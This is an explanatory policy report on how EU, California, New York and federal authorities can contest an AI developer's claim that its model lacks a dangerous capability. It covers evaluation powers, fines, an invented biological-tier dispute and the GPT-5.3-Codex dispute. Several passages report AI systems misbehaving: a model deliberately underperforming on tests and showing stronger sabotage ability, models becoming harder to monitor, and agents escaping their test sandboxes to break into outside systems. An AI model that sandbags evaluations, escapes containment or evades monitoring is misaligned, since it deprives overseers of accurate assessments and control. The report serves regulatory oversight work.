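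Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it could ask for complete test logs, the results of retests and the developer's reasons for ending the tests. It must set a deadline and warn the developer of the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A developer that hides a retest with a higher score could therefore be fined even if its original conclusion was correct.

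Article 92 gives the European Commission two grounds for evaluating the model itself. The first is to check compliance, if the information from earlier requests was insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risk. This ground does not require the Commission to request documents first, so a developer could not prevent such an evaluation by answering every question fully. These investigations typically follow an alert from the panel, but the Commission can open one without it.

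Before it demands access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue could clear up a simple misunderstanding, such as one about which version of the model produced a score.

### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations work. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect. Where appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, the Commission can demand:

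- the model's weights and source code
- internal access, including every level of access that the developer gives its own staff
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it

This access is much more than the Code expressly guarantees to independent external evaluators. Access to the infrastructure could help experts confirm that they are testing the model customers use. With the weights, they could fine-tune the model themselves instead of asking the developer to do it.

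The developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds. A test with ten attempts at each of 200 tasks requires 2,000 runs, which would take 40 days at a limit of 50 runs a day. The experts might then cut the number of attempts, which would probably lower the score.

The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. This prevents the developer from training the model on the questions or preparing its defence before the experts have finished.

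### Who the experts are

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. To assess their independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with others, and their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and remain independent throughout the appointment.

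A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. This flexibility is useful because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with developers. But it also means a developer may dispute an appointment because of such a contract. The developer can submit objections, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. An objection based only on dislike of the expert's published views would probably fail.

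### What the Commission must show

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union ...". Suspicious documents alone are not enough. But the Commission does not have to prove that the model would cause a disaster, or even that it has reached the developer's own capability threshold.

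The developer sets the threshold, so a model could be well below a tier that was set too high and still give the Commission good reason for concern. Safeguards could also be strong enough to remove the concern about a model that is above its tier.

The burden of proof therefore shifts during a dispute. A signatory must first justify in its Model Report why the risk is acceptable, and gaps in its evidence count against it. To require mitigation, the Commission must substantiate its own concern. To impose a fine, it must find that the developer intentionally or negligently broke a rule or failed to comply with a request.

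Article 93 sets no separate threshold for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Read literally, it lets the Commission recall a model without evaluating it, but requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand a new filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that result easily, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate and a recall harms a business far more than a filter does.

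If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach on first examination. The Commission could not use this power against a developer that appeared to have followed every rule, even if its model posed such a risk.

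A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to impose interim measures. That power appears in the Implementing Regulation but not in Articles 90 to 93 or 101 of the Act. The Act lets the Commission adopt "detailed arrangements" and "procedural safeguards", and a lawyer could argue that a power to block a model is neither. No court is known to have considered the question.

### An invented dispute over a biological tier

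Suppose a developer's Framework puts a model in a biological risk tier if it can complete at least 60% of 200 laboratory-planning tasks. A task counts as complete if any attempt succeeds. The new model scores 42% with five attempts at each task. The developer adds 6.8 points for sampling error and 5 for under-elicitation, which gives 53.8%. The developer concludes in its Model Report that the model is below the tier, and releases it without the filters that the tier requires.

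The AI Office notices in the evidence file that the score was still rising when testing stopped, from 31% after one attempt to 38% after three and 42% after five. The office asks for the logs and an explanation. The developer replies that more attempts would have been expensive and that it did not try fine-tuning. The office decides that this information is not enough to judge compliance, consults the AI Board and opens an evaluation.

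The Commission's experts use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, fine-tune it on similar tasks, give it better search tools and allow 20 attempts. The model completes 136 of the 200 tasks, or 68%. The margin of sampling error is about 6.5 points, so even the lower end of the range, 61.5%, is above the tier.

The developer objects that no attacker could fine-tune the model, because customers cannot get the weights and the company does not sell fine-tuning. This is reasonable, since the Code asks developers to match their testing to what the attackers in their own risk scenarios could do. The experts could answer the objection by repeating the test without fine-tuning.

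**The developer is right.** The model scores 49% without fine-tuning, or about 56% after allowing for sampling error. The original conclusion holds for now, and the Commission takes no further action. If it has already opened formal proceedings, it closes them by decision. It can reopen them if the developer's information proves misleading or the systemic risk changes significantly, for instance because the developer starts selling fine-tuning.

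**The developer offers a settlement.** The model scores 65% without fine-tuning, and in a structured dialogue the developer offers to add the filters and improve its tests. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This may be the quickest way to protect people. But the Commission would not have to decide whether the original finding was wrong, and Article 93 does not require it to publish the commitments.

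If the developer refuses to settle, the Commission can cite the experts' results as evidence of a serious and substantiated concern and require the filters. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it.

The Commission might require the developer to take the model off the market if its filters were easy to get round. The developer of a closed model could cut off access in the EU. If anyone could download the weights, a recall would stop official distribution but would not remove the copies people already had.

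The Commission could fine the developer for the inadequate testing even if the developer had since added the filters, unless the Commission had already accepted commitments from the developer and declared the matter closed. Before imposing a fine, it would open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer would have at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence, and could ask for more time.

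The developer would also get access to the Commission's file. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could see most documents without redactions, so the company's own engineers might have to defend their work without seeing every question in the Commission experts' test. Withholding questions would protect the test for future use but make it harder for the engineers to find mistakes in it.

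Article 101 of the AI Act caps the fine the European Commission can impose at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million cap applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the cap at 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same cap for every breach it lists. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

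This process could easily take longer than the model stays in use, since leading developers now replace their models every few months. Withdrawing the old model would not end the developer's liability. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

### A wrong finding and an inadequate assessment

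The Commission could accuse the hypothetical developer of reaching the wrong conclusion, testing badly, or both. The distinction matters because either accusation can be true without the other.

| | The assessment was adequate | The assessment was inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding is right** | Nothing to contest | A fine is possible, but there may be no danger to reduce |
| **The finding is wrong** | The Commission can require mitigation, but a fine for the original tests is unlikely | The Commission can require mitigation and impose a fine |

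Suppose the experts had reached 68% only with a technique that researchers published three months after the model's release. The finding would be wrong today, but the developer might have used the best methods available at the time. The Commission could still require filters, but it would struggle to show negligence unless the developer had ignored the new technique when it should have updated its Model Report.

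If the model in the hypothetical dispute scored only 49% without fine-tuning, the developer's conclusion would be right, but its original test would still have been too weak to support it.

An inadequate assessment is usually easier to establish, because the Commission can often do it from the developer's own records, without running the model or agreeing with the developer about how dangerous it is. In the invented case, the developer stopped at five attempts while the score was still rising and never tried fine-tuning, which anyone who knows the Code's elicitation standard can recognize as inadequate.

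To show that the finding itself is wrong, the Commission needs specialists, access to the model and enough time to test it better than the developer did. It must then defend its methods as realistic. The Commission has one advantage, because a clear demonstration of the capability outweighs many failed attempts to elicit it. But even a clear demonstration may not settle the matter if the developer's threshold is vague. For example, no test score would automatically determine whether a model had reached Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

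It is easier for the Commission to show that a developer tested poorly than that its finding is wrong, but the remedy is weaker. Article 93 lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to evaluate models for systemic risk is in Article 55. The Commission therefore has no express power under Article 93 to order a developer to repeat a poor test. It can still evaluate the model itself, negotiate a commitment or impose a fine. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a developer's lawyers would surely point it out.

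### Signatories and companies that have not signed

The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore still find that a signatory had breached the Act even if it had fully followed the Code. This would be difficult in practice, because the Act lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance and the Commission has endorsed the Code as adequate. The Commission would have a much better chance if it could show that the signatory had not followed the Code properly.

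The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, but breaking the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. A signatory could argue that it met the Act's requirements in some other way, though it would be awkward to argue that a safety margin was unnecessary after promising to use one.

A company that has not signed the Code must show that it has "alternative adequate means of compliance". It must explain how it established that a model lacked a dangerous capability and why its method was good enough, but it does not need risk tiers, safety margins or a Model Report in the Code's form. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing the company's measures with the Code's and explaining the gaps. If Meta had skipped external testing, for example, it would have to show what else it had done to catch its own mistakes.

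According to Christoph, the guidelines promise signatories more trust, while other companies should expect more requests for information and have to give more detail. The Commission must also take account of commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine, but Article 101 does not require these to reduce the fine in every case. A signatory that tried to comply would presumably benefit, but breaking a commitment might count against it.

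### Enforcement up to early December 2026

The AI Office prefers to begin informally. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if the dialogues are not enough. The office had been holding these dialogues for a year before it could compel answers.

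It sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Two days later, Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She said the safety questions concerned:

- how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models
- how much access they give external evaluators
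- how they respond to safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine.

The question about external evaluators is the most relevant to claims that a model lacks a capability, because a negative result is weaker evidence when evaluators had poor access to the model. None of the reported topics directly concerns whether a developer was right to place a model below a threshold.

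The Commission's language became firmer in September. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". It also reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them. These tests could produce evidence about the models' hacking abilities, but they are not known to be formal evaluations under Article 92.

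The August requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office. In October, the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, as the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny.

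According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel's experts reportedly warned that leading developers' safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported. The panel is not known to have issued a qualified alert.

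The Commission sent both companies further questions in November. Uuk writes that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Those reports bear on inability claims because testers may miss sandbagging in a model that is hard to monitor.

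On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

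If the Commission takes that approach, its first case will be about an inadequate assessment rather than a wrong finding. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk that its models would escape the test environment, without deciding whether any of them had crossed a capability threshold. It would still have to overcome the argument that the Act does not cover testing before release.

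As of 6 December 2026, the Commission is not known to have publicly overturned any developer's finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. There is also no known public record of an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure or an Article 101 fine. Developers may have resolved earlier disagreements privately in the compliance dialogues by changing their tests or safeguards before the Commission needed to use its formal powers.

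Four months is too short to conclude much from this. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Staff and expertise

The Commission says it has built the structures and skills it needs for enforcement. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the Scientific Panel gives it access to specialists it might struggle to hire. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. Its listed fields of expertise include capability evaluation and cyber offence. At least two members, Cassidy Nelson and Jassi Pannu, specialise in biosecurity, although biology is not listed separately.

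These experts are advisers with other jobs, so they cannot replace a permanent team. In May 2026, Christoph described the unit overseeing the most capable models as small and the supply of qualified independent evaluators as even more limited. Christoph also cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. By comparison, the Commission had a larger staff and years of experience in competition cases when it began enforcing its platform law.

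The review of Google DeepMind's scheming argument took about four person-months to examine one inability claim, without testing the model. If the office reviewed ten models a year, each with an inability claim for each of the Code's four specified risks, the same level of scrutiny would take roughly 160 person-months, or more than 13 full-time staff. The office might work faster, because Model Reports should contain much of the information that the DeepMind reviewers had to reconstruct. But this rough estimate excludes the evaluations themselves and the legal work of defending the results against companies that can afford far more lawyers and engineers.

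The office will therefore have to choose which models to evaluate. It could learn most from those that developers place just below a threshold, particularly where a developer relies on that conclusion to do without safeguards. A model far below every threshold is less likely to be dangerous, and if the developer already treats a model as dangerous, the office would do better to test the safeguards.

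## How US authorities can contest a developer's finding

No US authority appears to have a power like the European Commission's to demand access to a model and test it. California's SB 53 doesn't grant one, and New York's amended RAISE Act doesn't seem to either. An attorney general who doubts a developer's finding that a model is below a threshold has to challenge it indirectly, which SB 53 allows in four ways.

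| Route | What the attorney general would have to prove | How an honest but wrong inability claim can escape |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading statement | The statement concerned catastrophic risk or its management, and was materially false or misleading | The developer made it in good faith, and it was reasonable at the time |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | The framework required a step that the developer did not take | The developer followed its own procedure and got the wrong answer |
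| Unreported incident | An event met the legal definition, and the developer discovered it but did not report it in time | Nothing has gone wrong yet, or the harm falls outside the definition |
| Disclosure by an employee | Nothing, since a disclosure only supplies evidence for the other routes | The employees believed the finding too |

### False and misleading statements

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement can still violate the law.

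In the hypothetical hacking test, the developer's public statement that the model "did not reach our threshold" was literally true. An attorney general could still call it misleading, because it left out that the model had a fair attempt at only 11 of the 40 tasks. If nobody at the company had read the logs, the case would depend on whether a reasonable developer would publish a low score without checking why the model failed.

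A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' disclosures, so the attorney general would have to show what careful developers do, probably through expert witnesses. The EU Code could be useful evidence because a company that has signed it has already accepted that testers should find and fix the bugs and refusals that lower scores, and could hardly call the same precaution unreasonable in California.

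A developer that tested carefully but wrongly reported that its model lacked a capability would probably not be penalized. This protection is defensible, since fining companies for honest mistakes would encourage them to publish less. But it should not last forever, because a developer that repeats the claim after learning of good evidence against it is making a new statement, which may no longer be reasonable.

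A company's own definitions can also make a statement hard to contest. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the levels in California's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could truthfully report that a model was below a threshold in that framework, and the model might still pose a catastrophic risk under California's statute.

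SB 53 bans every frontier developer from misleading the public about its models, but the act's penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore break the ban without facing a penalty under the act.

### Breaking one's own framework

The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its framework has broken the law even if it sincerely believes it is following it. The attorney general does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or even that the developer's finding is wrong.

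The framework duty is the easiest route for contesting a finding when a company has promised something specific, such as giving the model ten attempts at each task. But if the company allowed all ten and the model would have succeeded only on the fifteenth, the company kept its promise and the finding stands even though it is wrong.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating this duty by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

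The framework contains a table of capability levels, the risks they create and the safeguards they call for. Under the safeguards column, OpenAI must protect against misalignment when it uses a model with "High" cybersecurity capability on a large scale internally, with no further condition. In the risk column, however, OpenAI writes that a model able to bypass the company's controls could undermine its oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

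OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, treated the model as High in cybersecurity, a first for an OpenAI launch. In it, OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy. Whether OpenAI owed the safeguards therefore depended on a claim that the model lacked it.

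| | Critics' reading: High cyber capability is enough | OpenAI's reading: the model must also have long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| What the attorney general would have to prove | OpenAI used the model widely inside the company without adequate misalignment safeguards | The same, and that the model had long-range autonomy |
| Main evidence | The framework and OpenAI's records | Tests of the model |

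On the critics' reading, OpenAI had already supplied some of the evidence by writing in the card that its monitoring of internal use, which did not happen in real time, would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal risks. On OpenAI's reading, the attorney general would have to prove that the model was capable of long-range autonomy, even though OpenAI itself admitted that it had no "robust evaluations" for this ability and relied on proxy tests.

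The published results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI's definition also includes tricking people when an attack requires it, which the simulated network tests did not obviously measure.

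Apollo Research found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge tests. It also found that the model was better at sabotage than its predecessors, and said this may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability".

OpenAI used two standards of proof in the same system card. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to autonomy as well, it would probably have needed the safeguards on either reading.

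An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, and that the company was confident it complied with SB 53. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove its claim, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and as far as is publicly known, it had announced no finding by early December 2026.

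The critics' reading of the table is stronger, because OpenAI put its requirements in the safeguards column and attached no condition there. OpenAI has some support elsewhere in the Preparedness Framework, which lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy. A court would also have to decide whether the framework was the document that SB 53 made binding in February.

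The same accusation would be harder to prove today. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which now binds the company in California, promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and does not expressly require misalignment safeguards at any cyber tier. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was also preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

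### Incident reports

A serious incident can show that a developer was wrong to claim its model lacked a dangerous capability, and large developers face a penalty if they fail to report such an incident. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York will give them 72 hours. The New York deadline will also run from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a company there will gain little by putting off its own conclusion.

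California's AI law defines an incident narrowly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. One reason the article gave was that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. The better reason is that the attack caused no known death, injury or billion-dollar loss.

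Even a reportable incident might not prompt anyone to re-examine the original finding. The act requires the report to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, but not whether the developer had previously concluded that the model could not do what it did.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants SB 53 to be stricter and require monitoring during training and evaluation for incidents such as breaking into computer systems. This would give the state records it could use to check claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost of complying could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors.

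### Employees who disagree

Employees may know that the developer stopped a test early or left out a higher score. SB 53 protects those who tell the attorney general, if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

The protection covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many capability testers. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

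A tester could reveal a violation by producing a message in which a manager ordered the team to omit the results of a retest, but the opinion that 50 attempts would have been better than ten is not enough on its own. Illinois's act also protects whistleblowers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of New York's amended act lists no whistleblower protections.

### Penalties

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

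For an invented company with annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU maximum is €600 million. If a dollar and a euro are worth the same, the comparison looks like this:

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Time the company takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 26 minutes |
| New York, one later violation | $3 million | 79 minutes |
| EU | €600 million | 11 days |

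SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. An attorney general might argue that a developer broke the act three times with one model, by publishing a misleading report, skipping a promised test and failing to report an incident. The total penalty would still be only $3 million, or 0.5% of the EU maximum.

Bad publicity might worry the company more than the fine. The penalty section of SB 53 does not provide for a court order requiring the company to correct the claim, add safeguards or withdraw the model. An attorney general who wants such an order has to seek it under other laws.

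### Subpoenas and older laws

SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, and California has already used some of them. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state sought more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose.

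With a subpoena, the state could obtain the test logs, retests and internal objections that a short transparency report leaves out, and check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. The state could still miss an ability that the developer missed, because a subpoena does not by itself produce a better test. Reading the logs also takes expertise. The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that the attorney general's office was expanding its expertise.

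In November, California sued OpenAI over the summer's hacking incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It also reportedly accuses OpenAI of stonewalling investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Those laws let the state seek an injunction as well as penalties. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were strictly controlled while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

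The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, and it disputes the company's assurances about containing them. Its case does not centre on a conclusion that a model fell below a threshold, but an attorney general could use the same approach against a company that advertised a model, on poor evidence, as unable to help with an attack.

States without a frontier AI law can also act. In an August letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to preserve records of its hacking tests and the safeguards around them, and to stop tests that prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation until it could show that it could run them safely. A long halt would have kept OpenAI from finding out whether a model is below its cyber threshold, because it needs such tests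 to do so.

California has some additional influence over OpenAI. The state said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that it had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" after the company's restructuring. Those concessions do not bind other developers.

### What New York and Illinois may add

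New York's new office could make these cases easier to prove. It could use its rulemaking power to require developers to include details of their testing whenever they conclude that a model falls below a threshold. The state could then penalise a company for leaving out the number of attempts, without proving that the omission misled anyone. The office probably could not use the same power to test models itself. Large developers will pay its operating costs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

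Companies will probably use one framework for Illinois, California and New York, so a deviation from it that an auditor reports in Illinois could become evidence in the other two states.

### Federal preemption after the November elections

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where this happens. In its analysis of New York's amendments, Davis Wright Tremaine described the California and New York laws as possible prime targets for the Trump administration. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that hinder a "minimally burdensome national standard". The administration has also called for preemption of state laws that regulate AI development.

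An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. No court appears to have struck down either state's law on this ground. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, so Congress is less likely to pass a bill that simply removes the state laws.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) considers strong federal AI legislation much more likely after the elections, but notes that it would need President Trump's signature. He might demand preemption of state AI laws in return. According to The Star, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has warned against giving Congress exclusive authority because it has deadlocked on data protection and AI in the past.

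A federal law that preempted the three state laws and let an agency test models would do more than those laws do now to expose false claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A federal law that only required companies to publish their conclusions would do less, particularly if it also displaced the consumer protection laws that California is using against OpenAI.

### Federal powers, existing and proposed

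CAISI cannot compel a developer to submit a model, but other parts of the federal government have some leverage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business claims, and Duball cites reports of an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers. WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas from the new Congress (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026), so a committee might demand the evidence behind a capability finding.

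The government can also restrict a model on national security grounds. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic suspended access to powerful models in June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A federal export-control directive had required it to cut off foreign nationals. Such an order can take effect quickly, but the public may never learn whether the government disagreed with the developer's assessment or only wanted to keep a capable model from foreigners.

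Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed much broader powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

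Under this plan, an authority could challenge a developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability before anyone was harmed, without proving that the developer had lied or broken a promise. The government would still need a standard for deciding which training was too risky. If it adopted the developers' own thresholds, a company could avoid having its training blocked by setting a high threshold, just as it can now avoid safeguards.

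David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand delays that might ruin a smaller competitor. Congress could reduce the problem with a revenue threshold like the states' $500 million. The plan would also let people Anthropic did not choose review its judgments, including its uncertain conclusion that its Mythos models fall below CB-2.
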